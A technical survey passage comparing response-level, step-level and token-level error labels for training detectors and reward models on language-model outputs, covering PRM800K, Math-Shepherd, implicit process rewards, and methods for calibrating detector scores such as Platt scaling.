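How much work response-level labels save depends on how the responses are judged. If a dataset has reference answers, or a program has tests, judging a response takes almost no work, while marking the error takes extra work. To judge an open-ended answer of several paragraphs carefully, someone has to check the facts one by one, which also locates the errors. The response labels that Fujikawa and Sato used for long answers were summaries of entity labels. In the procedure of Fonseca and colleagues, a single request to the labelling model returns both the verdict and the false passages, so leaving out the passages would save only the few tokens needed to quote them.

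Response-level labels are enough for answers of up to about 35 tokens that contain one main fact, if the user only needs to know whether the answer is correct. A probe on the last token is a reasonable start, and max-pooling adds a little accuracy with almost no extra work. Fine-grained labels add little because it is usually obvious which fact is in question.

For long answers with many errors, a detector trained on response-level labels can roughly rank answers, for example to decide which ones a person should review first. The detector should combine evidence from the whole answer by taking the maximum or the average. An AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 is too low for automatic decisions, though training on more than 1,000 answers might raise it.

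Fine-grained labels are worth using when answers are long and contain only one or two errors. A response-level label of "incorrect" doesn't show which of the hundreds of tokens are wrong, and averaging the token scores nearly erases the evidence from the few that are. Taking the maximum score can preserve that evidence, but the detector still has to learn which tokens to score highly from response-level labels alone. Fine-grained labels show it where the errors are. They also let training focus on the first token of an error, where Snel and Oh found the strongest signal.

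If readers need to see which words to distrust, a project should train on fine-grained labels unless it has very many response-level labels and has checked that the resulting highlights are accurate. That check also requires some fine-grained labels. Teneggi and colleagues tested their detectors with slice labels for 1,000 scans, less than 6% of the number needed to train on slices.

When errors are rare, a project can collect both response-level and token-level labels with little extra work. A reliable "correct" verdict on an answer already labels every token in it as correct, so annotators need to mark errors only in the answers judged incorrect. If 5% of 1,000 answers contain an error, annotators mark 50. At six minutes each, the marking takes five hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000.

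## Step labels and final-answer labels in mathematical reasoning

Most problems in mathematical datasets have one known answer, so a program can label a whole solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Labeling the individual steps requires a reader who can follow the argument. Researchers can get response-level labels with little effort, then add step labels to the same solutions and measure how much they help. Few other kinds of text allow such a direct comparison.

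The estimators in these studies are called reward models because developers also use their scores as rewards when training other models. An outcome reward model learns from a label on the final answer alone, while a process reward model learns from a label on each step. Both give high scores to correct work, so a higher score means more confidence, not more error.

### What each model learns from the same solution

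Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, sells a quarter of the pens and prices the rest at £2 each. A model is asked what the remaining pens are worth. The correct answer is £144, but the model makes an error in the second of its four steps.

| Step | Final-answer label | Label for the steps so far | Labels up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens | wrong | correct | correct |
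| 2. A quarter of 96 is 26 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3. 96 − 26 = 70 pens remain | wrong | wrong | none |
| 4. 70 × £2 = £140 | wrong | wrong | none |

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained outcome models by labelling every step according to whether the final answer was correct. For process models, they labelled each step according to whether all the steps so far were correct, so a valid subtraction counts as wrong if it follows an error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did not label steps after the first error, partly so that labelling the steps would take about as much work as carefully judging the whole solution.

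The first step, 12 × 8 = 96, gets a negative final-answer label in this solution but a positive one in the many solutions that begin with it and end correctly. If 70% of all solutions that begin with this step end correctly, the score that minimises the training loss is 0.7. An outcome model's score after step 1 therefore estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, while a process model's score should be close to 1. After step 2 both scores should fall, because few solutions with the wrong quarter end correctly. An outcome model can thus learn to lower its score after errors that nobody marked, as in multiple-instance learning.

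To rank whole solutions, a process model has to combine its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Other researchers take the lowest score. The product shrinks with every added step, so it favours short solutions more than the minimum does.

### Little difference on school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. They sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems, about 680,000 in all, and trained an outcome model on the final-answer labels.

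Uesato and colleagues recruited 21 of 91 candidates to label steps. To qualify, a candidate had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. They worked only on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and read three solutions to each. After the researchers removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, 1,560 solutions remained, with 9,856 step labels. The process model started from the outcome model's weights, so it had learned from both final-answer labels and step labels.

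The table shows the results when each method chose one of 96 solutions to each test problem. For the last column, people read 200 solutions per method, all with correct answers.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The process model leads by about nine of the 1,319 test problems and about two of the 200 solutions that people read. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

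The outcome model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a correct first step doesn't reveal whether the final answer will be correct. But the scores also agreed more often with the step labels on the last step, where the two labels differ only if a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to right answers.

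Step labels can, in principle, add most when the final answer is right but a step is wrong, because a final-answer label misses the error. One solution in the study reached the correct total of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". These solutions are also the hardest to label. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.92 when they located the first mistake in the training solutions, but 0.34 when they judged whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

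### PRM800K and a clear lead for step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, and collected far more step labels. For their dataset, PRM800K, people labeled about 800,000 steps as good, bad or neutral. The steps come from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators "convincing" wrong solutions rather than a random sample. These solutions had an incorrect final answer but a high score from the current process model, so each contained a mistake that the model had probably missed. The researchers retrained the model as labels came in and used the new version to choose the next solutions.

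On 500 test problems, the process model picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates per problem 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process model's lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 candidates each, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

The two models had trained on different solutions, however. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and came from uniform sampling. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that changed only the labels. They trained small models on identical solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

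- step labels from the large process model;
- one verdict per solution from the same large model;
- one verdict per solution from checking the final answer.

When the small models chose among 500 candidates, those trained on step labels did best at every training size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Verdicts from the large model were better training labels than final-answer checks, because the large model could reject right answers with faulty reasoning. The experiment is the cleanest evidence that knowing where an error occurs is useful in itself. However, it replaced human annotators with a model trained on human labels, so it leaves out some of their inconsistency.

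Lightman and colleagues used the same set-up to estimate the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. They trained a small process model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then filled 80% of each training set with the wrong solutions that the model rated most convincing, and the rest with the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong. From the slope of the results, they estimated that labelling one solution chosen this way was as useful as labelling about 2.6 chosen at random. The benefit seemed to shrink when the training set included 200 of the 1,000 candidates, probably because the selected solutions were less varied. Retraining the small model between rounds of selection was unstable and did not help.

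### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale, since PRM800K has nearly fifty times as many human-labelled solutions as the DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues. In their own small experiment, a process model trained on few labelled solutions performed about as well as an outcome model trained on many, which is roughly the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made. Because the DeepMind process model was initialized from the trained outcome model, that study measured how much 1,560 solutions with step labels add to about 680,000 final-answer labels, and found that they add little.

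How much information step labels add also depends on the difficulty of the problems. When most solutions are wrong, labeling another one wrong conveys little information. Suppose 90% of ten-step solutions contain an error, and the first error is equally likely to occur at any step. Labeling a whole solution right or wrong then provides 0.47 bits on average, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying the first wrong step adds an average of 0.9 × log₂10, or about 3 bits. On GSM8K, solutions are shorter and more of them are right, so the right-or-wrong label provides more information and the location of the first error adds less.

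The value of checking the reasoning behind right answers also varies. In the DeepMind study, 3% to 20% of right answers were reached through faulty steps, depending on how the model was trained and how its answer was chosen. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference, and found almost no such cases on MATH-500 for any model it tested. When such cases are this rare, the correctness of the final answer is nearly as good a response-level label as one from a careful reading.

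### Estimating step labels from completions

The price of human step labels led researchers to look for a way to derive them from the answer key. The method of *Math-Shepherd* (2023) treats a step as good if it can still lead to the right answer:

1. Cut a solution off after step i.
2. Have a second model, the completer, finish it N times.
3. Count how many of the N completions reach the known answer.

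A step can be labelled automatically by sampling N completions from it and counting the number, k, that reach the correct final answer. The soft label is k/N. The hard label is 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* used eight completions per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. At that rate, labelling a six-step solution takes 48 completions and no human annotation.

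When used to choose among 256 solutions, the resulting process model beat an outcome model for all three generators tested. Its lead was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 on 500 MATH problems. The larger lead on MATH fits the view that step labels matter more on harder problems.

But the chance of reaching the right answer does not show whether a step is correct, because a completer can recover from an error. In the pen problem, a good completer may correctly compute a quarter of 96 as 24 and reach £144. Suppose seven of eight completions succeed after step 1, three after step 2, one after step 3 and none after step 4. The soft labels are then 0.875, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. The hard labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which place the first error in step 4 instead of step 2.

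Correct steps can fail the test too. If the completer solves a hard problem only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step is labeled "wrong". A faulty step with the same 10% chance of recovery would be labeled "wrong" just as often.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much completion-based labels harm process reward models. They had trained their own models on such labels, with disappointing results. They then labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with completions and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge every step, and trained a model on each set of labels. They trained a third model on about 264,000 examples from PRM800K.

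They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or declare the solution correct. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The last column shows how often each model picked a right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven other test sets.

| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight |
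|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best average F1 from less than a third as many examples, but this comparison is not fully controlled because the people had labelled different solutions. The comparison between completion labels and judge labels is controlled, and judge labels did clearly better on the two hardest sets. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on completion labels accepted only 41% of the correct solutions, against 97% for the model trained on judge labels. This would be expected if the completion-trained model had learned to estimate the chance of success, since a correct step in an olympiad problem is often not followed by a correct final answer.

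The last column reverses the order, though all three models are within a point of each other and none beats a majority vote, which scores 66.2. Picking a solution with the right answer does not require finding the faulty step, and an estimate of success may suit the task better. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing process models give their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that their scores mostly reflect whether the answer is right. Best-of-N results are therefore a poor basis for choosing an estimator meant to show readers where a solution goes wrong.

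Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to keep a solution only if the completions and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the solutions pass. A model trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, though both had done equally poorly before. This is probably because a soft label of 0.375 on a correct step mostly reflects how difficult the problem is.

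Comparing the success rate after each step with the rate before it helps distinguish a wrong step from a hard problem. In the pen problem, the rate falls from 0.875 to 0.375 at step 2, whereas a correct step in a hard problem might leave it unchanged at 0.1. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by relative progress in this way, for a model that writes tests to expose bugs in programs. People checked 450 of the labels and corrected 46 (10%). They could see each label as they judged it, so the true error rate may be higher.

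Formal verification tools can label steps without this guesswork. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions a recent line of work that trains step verifiers on these labels instead of on human annotations. The approach needs steps that a program can check. Even where cheaper labels exist, human labels often serve as seed data and as the benchmark for other methods, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).

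### Learning step scores from final answers alone

If outcome models already react to faulty steps, step labels may be unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turn this idea into a method. They train a language model π, starting from a frozen reference model π_ref, and define the reward for a response y as

r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where β is a constant. With a cross-entropy loss, training pushes σ(r) towards 1 for solutions with the right answer and towards 0 for the others. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, r is a sum over tokens, and the part that belongs to one step can serve as that step's reward:

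step reward = β × ln(π(step | earlier text) / π_ref(step | earlier text))

If β is 1 and the trained model gives step 2 of the pen solution a fifth of the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is ln 0.2, or −1.6. With rewards of 0.1, −0.3 and −0.2 for the other steps, the total reward r is −2.0 and σ(r) is 0.12. Step 2 has the lowest reward, even though nobody labelled any of the steps.

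On MATH, this implicit process reward model beat a strong baseline in the style of *Math-Shepherd* with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not improve it further. These results seriously challenge the use of completion-based labels, but challenge the use of human labels less. Completion-based labels come from the same answer key as the outcome labels, so they may add little information, whereas a reader can spot a faulty step that the answer key does not reveal. The loss also constrains only the total, so a model could reach −2.0 by spreading the penalty evenly over the four steps. Measuring how well the model chooses solutions would not reveal this, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows.

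A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia et al., 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The paper proves that learning from outcome rewards requires no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Many researchers had expected an exponential gap. If each of ten steps has two plausible versions, there are only 20 versions of steps but 1,024 possible solutions, and outcome rewards seemed to require data on roughly all 1,024.

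The theorem depends on standard coverage assumptions, roughly that the situations and choices that matter appear often enough in the training data. This condition is hard to meet for text because what a model should write next can depend on everything before it, so the same step after two different openings may count as two situations. A project that collects only a model's typical mistakes may not meet the condition.

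Polynomial factors can also be large in practice. If outcome rewards required more data by a factor equal to the square of the number of steps, a ten-step problem would take 100 times as many solutions. The theorem is therefore consistent with Lightman and colleagues' finding that step labels work better than final-answer labels when the number of solutions is equal. But it suggests that some of the gap comes from training methods that make poor use of outcomes, which is how Jia and colleagues interpret it.

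They also proved that a policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to the expected outcome, so step 2 of the pen solution has an advantage of 0.375 − 0.875 = −0.5. This result justifies using relative completion scores as training rewards, but the scores are imperfect labels of whether a step is correct, because a false step that the completer easily repairs has an advantage near zero.

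### Step rewards in recent training experiments

Results from 2026 are inconclusive. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small language models trained on GSM8K improved from 33.1% accuracy to 53.8% with outcome rewards and 63.7% with process rewards. This ten-point gap is too large to be sampling error on a test of 1,319 questions. But a mixture with 10% process reward reached only 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone. The benefit seems not to grow smoothly with the share of process reward, unless results vary by several points between training runs.

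*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process scores can reward fluent solutions that are wrong. Its method adjusts the scores of solutions with wrong answers to remove the process model's systematic bias in their favour, which improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. It concludes that process scores work best for comparing solutions within the limits that the final answer sets. A step score of 0.9 from such a model can't safely be read as a 90% chance that the step is correct.

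### Token labels against step labels

Min and colleagues compared their largest token-level detector, TokenHD-8B, with two process reward models from the Qwen team, one of which is nine times the size of TokenHD-8B. To get token scores from the process reward models, they assigned each step's score to every token in that step. The table shows token-level F1, in percent, on faulty solutions.

| Test set | 7B process model | 72B process model | TokenHD-8B |
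|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 26 | 35 | 65 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 18 | 22 | 68 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 8 | 14 | 66 |
| GPQA (science) | 5 | 8 | 65 |
| FinQA (finance) | 8 | 14 | 64 |

The gap of 30 to 57 points is weaker evidence than it seems of which model assesses the solutions better, because giving every token in a step the same score limits F1 even when the process model is right. If a wrong step has 40 tokens and the reference labels mark eight of them, a process model that flags exactly that step has 100% recall but 20% precision, for an F1 of 33%. On Math-500, a perfect step detector would have an F1 of 35%, the same as the 72B model, if about 21% of the tokens in wrong steps were wrong.

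The reference labels also favour TokenHD because GPT-5 and o3 marked errors throughout each solution, using the same instructions as the critics that labelled TokenHD's training data. A process model trained only up to the first error gets no training on later ones. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also be poorly suited to the process models.

The results outside mathematics are harder to dismiss. TokenHD-8B was trained only on mathematical solutions, yet its F1 hardly changes on science and finance, while the process models do much worse there than on Math-500. The comparison shows that a step-level model is a poor substitute for a token-level one when readers need to know exactly which words are wrong. Testing which kind of model recognises errors better would require the reverse comparison on ProcessBench, with each step given the highest TokenHD score of any token in it.

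Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to Math-500 problems and gave it up to three attempts to correct each one. Hints marked either the suspect tokens or the whole paragraphs around them. To isolate the effect of finer marking, they used the same detector for both kinds of hint.

| Hint | Corrected at the first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
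| None, only told that the answer is wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Reference error labels | 14.4% | 20.3% |

These percentages are all consistent with a set of 236 solutions. If that is the size of the set, token hints led to 47 corrections after three attempts, paragraph hints to 45 and no hints to 40, so the differences could be due to chance. Token hints may help more at the first attempt, with 27 corrections against 21. Even the reference labels led to only 48 corrections after three attempts, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini usually failed for some reason other than not knowing where its error was.

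## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

Few of the detectors described so far give calibrated scores as trained, and some of the methods that help them find rare errors make their scores less reliable as probabilities.

### Measuring calibration and skill

Let p_i be the error score of unit i, and let y_i be 1 if the unit is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Over N units,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

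Lower is better, but the score also depends on how common errors are. If a share q of the units is wrong, giving every unit the score q results in a Brier score of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 when half the units are wrong and only 0.0475 when 5% are. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over this baseline:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (q(1 − q))

A perfect estimator has a skill of 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the base rate has a negative skill. Gros and Devanbu say that forecasters in other fields conventionally consider a skill of 0.05 desirable.

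Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the units into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. If bin b contains n_b units,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share wrong in bin b − average score in bin b|

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong. An estimator flags 100 tokens, 35 of them wrong, and the other 900 contain the remaining 15 errors. The table compares two ways of scoring these groups with a constant score.

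| Scores | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every token | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 for suspicious tokens, 0.017 for the rest | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 for suspicious tokens, 0.10 for the rest | 0.10 | 0.0500 | −0.05 | 0.82 |

The constant score has no calibration error because every token falls into one bin, where the average score and the share of wrong tokens are both 5%. But a reader can't use it to decide which tokens to check first. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse". The scores in the last row rank the tokens in the same order as those in the second row, but they are so inflated that their Brier score is worse than the constant's.

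Collapse happens in practice. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrated the confidence of 14 open models that repair or revise code. For CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, a confidence score based on the geometric mean of all token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.03 after rescaling, compared with 0.04 for a score based on the least probable token. However, the first score's values fell into only two of the ten bins, and its Brier score was 0.24, the same as always predicting the base rate. The second score's values fell into eight bins, and its Brier score was 0.20, a skill of about 0.17. Lin and colleagues therefore report the number of occupied bins along with the calibration error.

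Equal-width bins are also too coarse for rare errors. If half the tokens score 0.01 and are wrong 9% of the time, and the other half score 0.09 and are wrong 1% of the time, a single bin covering both scores has zero calibration error even though the scores are backwards. Bins that each hold the same number of tokens would reveal the problem.

### How weighting wrong tokens distorts probabilities

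Many detectors give wrong tokens extra weight in training. Suppose a group of similar tokens has a true risk r of being wrong, and training multiplies the loss on wrong tokens by k. The average loss for a score s is then

−[k × r × ln s + (1 − r) × ln(1 − s)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the score that minimises it:

s / (1 − s) = k × r / (1 − r)

The weighting therefore multiplies the odds of error by k. If 5% of tokens are wrong, balancing the two classes requires k = 0.95/0.05 = 19. A token with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 1, so its score is 0.50. Solving for r gives the correction:

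r = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

| True risk | Score after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

Discarding correct tokens until the classes balance has the same effect. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) give the equivalent correction in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. If training keeps one in 19 correct tokens, the correction subtracts ln 19, or 2.94, from the log-odds of every score. They warn that the formula removes only the distortion caused by rebalancing.

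CORTEX uses this class ratio as its weight, so the formula applies to its token scores before smoothing. The formula does not work for Min and colleagues' loss, because they compute the weights separately for each solution. The ratio between the weights is 24 in a solution with 4% of its tokens wrong and 1 in a solution with half of them wrong. No single k can undo a weighting that varies between solutions, so their scores need a correction fitted to data.

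The weight of 10 that Obeso and colleagues give to tokens inside entities is different because it applies to correct and wrong entities alike. It multiplies both terms of the loss by the same factor, so the best score is still r. The weight can matter if the probe can't tell entities from ordinary words. Suppose the probe gives the same score to a group of tokens, half of them entity tokens, of which 20% are wrong, and half ordinary tokens, of which none are wrong. The best score for the group is 10% without the weight and 18% with it.

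The span-max loss changes the meaning of the scores more, because by the end of training it pushes the highest score in each entity towards the probability that the entity is wrong. The other tokens' scores can settle almost anywhere below that, so the highest score is the one to calibrate and show.

Medical data suggest that the distortion is often not worth accepting for better detection. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets after balancing the classes by duplicating, discarding or synthesising cases. AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. They point out that lowering the threshold of a calibrated model usually catches as many extra cases as balancing does. With balanced tokens, flagging scores above 0.50 is the same as flagging risks above 5% without balancing. However, Min and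 colleagues found a higher F1 with weighting even at matched false-alarm rates, so weighting can help a neural detector learn. In that case, it is worth keeping the weighting and correcting the scores afterwards.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports that class weights raised average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058 across five datasets and two kinds of decision-tree model, while discarding cases raised it to 0.186. Liu concludes that altering the data does the harm, not rebalancing the loss. But duplicating rare cases, which alters the data in a way equivalent to weighting, raised the error only to 0.064. A likelier explanation for the small effect of weighting is that trees grown until each leaf holds a single class give nearly the same answer whatever the weights. A probe trained with cross-entropy doesn't behave this way, so these results probably don't contradict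 the derivation.

Liu also found that the formula fails after SMOTE, a method that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. Planting errors in text to raise the base rate probably causes the same problem.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling learns the correction from labelled examples that the estimator did not train on. It fits a logistic regression with two parameters, a and c:

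calibrated risk = σ(a × z + c)

Here z is the estimator's score or some function of it. If a is positive, the order of the scores doesn't change, so AUC doesn't either.

Many projects use the probability s as z. Phelps and colleagues prove that this cannot correct an otherwise perfect model trained on rebalanced data. Using the log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), corrects such a model exactly, with a = 1 and c = −2.94 when k = 19. The two methods differ most for the riskiest tokens. A curve based on s that is correct for tokens with true risks of 1% and 20% is also nearly correct at 5%, but it never exceeds 37%, even for a token with a true risk of 90%.

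Using s directly suits models that push their scores towards the middle in a particular S-shaped pattern. When the shape of the error is unknown, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds, which needs more data than fitting two parameters. Temperature scaling, another common method, fixes c at zero and adjusts only a. It cannot remove the distortion from class weights, because a score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero and so stays at 0.50 whatever the temperature.

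The calibration examples must have the natural base rate of errors, and the quality of their labels matters as much as the number of examples. If the labels come from Claude, the calibrated score estimates the chance that Claude would flag an entity, which can differ from the chance that the entity is wrong. Given Claude's error rates on the planted-error test, a 30% chance of a flag corresponds to about a 22% chance that the entity is wrong, assuming Claude's mistakes are unrelated to the text. That assumption may not hold, so it is better to use a small set of human labels for the final calibration.

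### Four sources of confidence in code

Gros and Devanbu compared four ways to estimate which lines and tokens of a program will survive the smallest successful repair:

- **Token probability:** the probability that the writing model gave each token, with the lowest in the line as the line's confidence.
- **Repeated sampling:** the share of five further programs, sampled with more randomness, that keep the token. A line gets the average over its tokens.
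- **Stated confidence:** a number for each line, which the writing model gives after some reasoning. Every token inherits its line's number.
- **Probe:** a small network on the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters that reads the program.

They fitted Platt scaling on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The table shows the results for programs written by GPT-4o, pooled over four datasets.

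| Method | Line skill before scaling | Line skill after | Line calibration error before | Line calibration error after | Token skill before | Token skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Repeated sampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Probe, 0.5B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
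| Probe, 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Before scaling, only the probes do better than the base rate. Token probability has the lowest calibration error after scaling, but its skill of 0.03 shows that its scaled scores are close to the base rate. Sampling and stated confidence contain much more information than their raw skill suggests. Stated confidence ranks lines almost as well as the small probe (AUC 0.75 against 0.76), and a few hundred labels would probably be enough to fit its two scaling parameters. Its calibration error is still 0.11 after scaling, which suggests that a two-parameter curve does not fit the numbers GPT-4o gives.

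The probes did even better on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After scaling, line skill was 0.31 for the small probe, 0.33 for the large probe, 0.13 for repeated sampling and 0.10 for stated confidence. The large probe reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the code, but its skill is only 0.02 higher than that of the small probe, which reads a much smaller model. Gros and Devanbu attribute much of the improvement over the GPT-4o results to Qwen's more frequent and perhaps more obvious mistakes.

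Pooling the datasets makes all the trained methods look better. The published counts imply that about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens are wrong on HumanEval+, 17% on MBPP+, 28% on LiveCodeBench and 49% on RepoCod. An estimator that gave every token its dataset's error rate would have a token skill of about 0.06. Some of the small probe's 0.14 may come from these differences between datasets, and its skill falls sharply on datasets left out of training.

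### Calibrated parts do not give a calibrated whole

The probability that an answer contains an error depends on how errors in its parts are correlated, as well as on the score of each part. Suppose an answer has twenty entities, each with a calibrated 5% risk of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the entities are either all wrong or all right, the probability is 5%. If no two errors occur in the same answer, it is 100%.

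Real answers fall between these extremes. Suppose one answer in ten is about an obscure subject, where each entity has a 40% risk of error, and the risk elsewhere is about 1.1%. The average risk is still 5%, but only 28% of answers contain an error. An estimator that could detect obscure subjects would give their entities different scores, and multiplying would work better. Dependence between errors is a problem only where the scores do not already reflect it.

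Errors in code cluster strongly. About 30% of the tokens in Gros and Devanbu's GPT-4o programs are wrong, and a program averages 111 tokens. If the errors were independent, almost no program would be fully correct, but 60% are. In long generated answers, earlier mistakes also cause later ones. Amit and colleagues altered individual elements of partly written answers and found that later errors depended mainly on how much of the whole preceding answer was correct, rather than on nearby elements.

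Multiplying the confidences for each part of an answer, as is often done with process reward models, gives the exact probability that the whole answer is correct if each score is the probability that a part is correct given that all earlier parts are correct. A model can learn this probability from labels that stop at the first error, like those of Lightman and colleagues. If the labels mark every wrong entity, the model learns a different quantity, and multiplying its entity confidences usually overstates the risk of error in long answers. Multiplication also magnifies small calibration errors. If the true risk per entity is 3% but the model estimates 5%, the estimated chance of an error in twenty independent entities is 64% instead of 46%.

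Taking the highest risk among the parts can instead underestimate the risk of the whole. If the parts are calibrated, the maximum is a lower bound, because the whole is at least as likely to contain an error as its riskiest part. This method suits the tokens of a single date, which are usually right or wrong together, but not twenty separate facts.

The average risk is the expected share of parts that are wrong, however the errors cluster. Twenty entities that each have a 5% risk of error contain one error on average in all the cases above. An interface can therefore report "about one error expected in this answer" from calibrated entity scores alone. It needs labels for whole answers only if it reports the chance that an answer has no errors.

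### Calibrating each level from its own labels

The rule for combining token scores matters less when there are labels for the larger unit. Gros and Devanbu tried several ways of combining token scores from repeated sampling into line scores. Before scaling, the skill was 0.03 with the ordinary average, −0.14 with the geometric mean and −0.28 with the minimum. After Platt scaling on line labels, all three had a skill of 0.13 or 0.14.

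However, rescaling cannot restore information lost when token probabilities are combined into one score. In the code revisions that Lin and colleagues studied, most tokens had probabilities near 1, so averaging hid the few that were much lower. After scaling, the averages fell into one to four bins on the bug-repair task, while the minimums fell into five to nine. The minimum had a smaller advantage on security repairs, where its scores sometimes all fell into one bin.

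Training on tokens, lines and whole programs together avoids fixed rules for combining token scores. The probes of Gros and Devanbu reduce each token's hidden state to 32 features, take the highest value of each feature over any chosen set of tokens, and pass these values to a logistic regression. The training loss is the sum of the token, line and program losses, weighted equally. The same probe can therefore learn a line's risk of error from line labels, including how errors cluster within the line. Using squared error as the loss, as in the Brier score, rewards calibration directly.

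They did not compare joint training with separate probes for each level, so its benefit is unproven. The design also doesn't force the levels to agree. A line can receive a lower risk than one of its tokens, which is inconsistent because one wrong token makes the line wrong. Raising the line's risk to that of its riskiest token would fix this, but the adjusted risks would need another calibration check.

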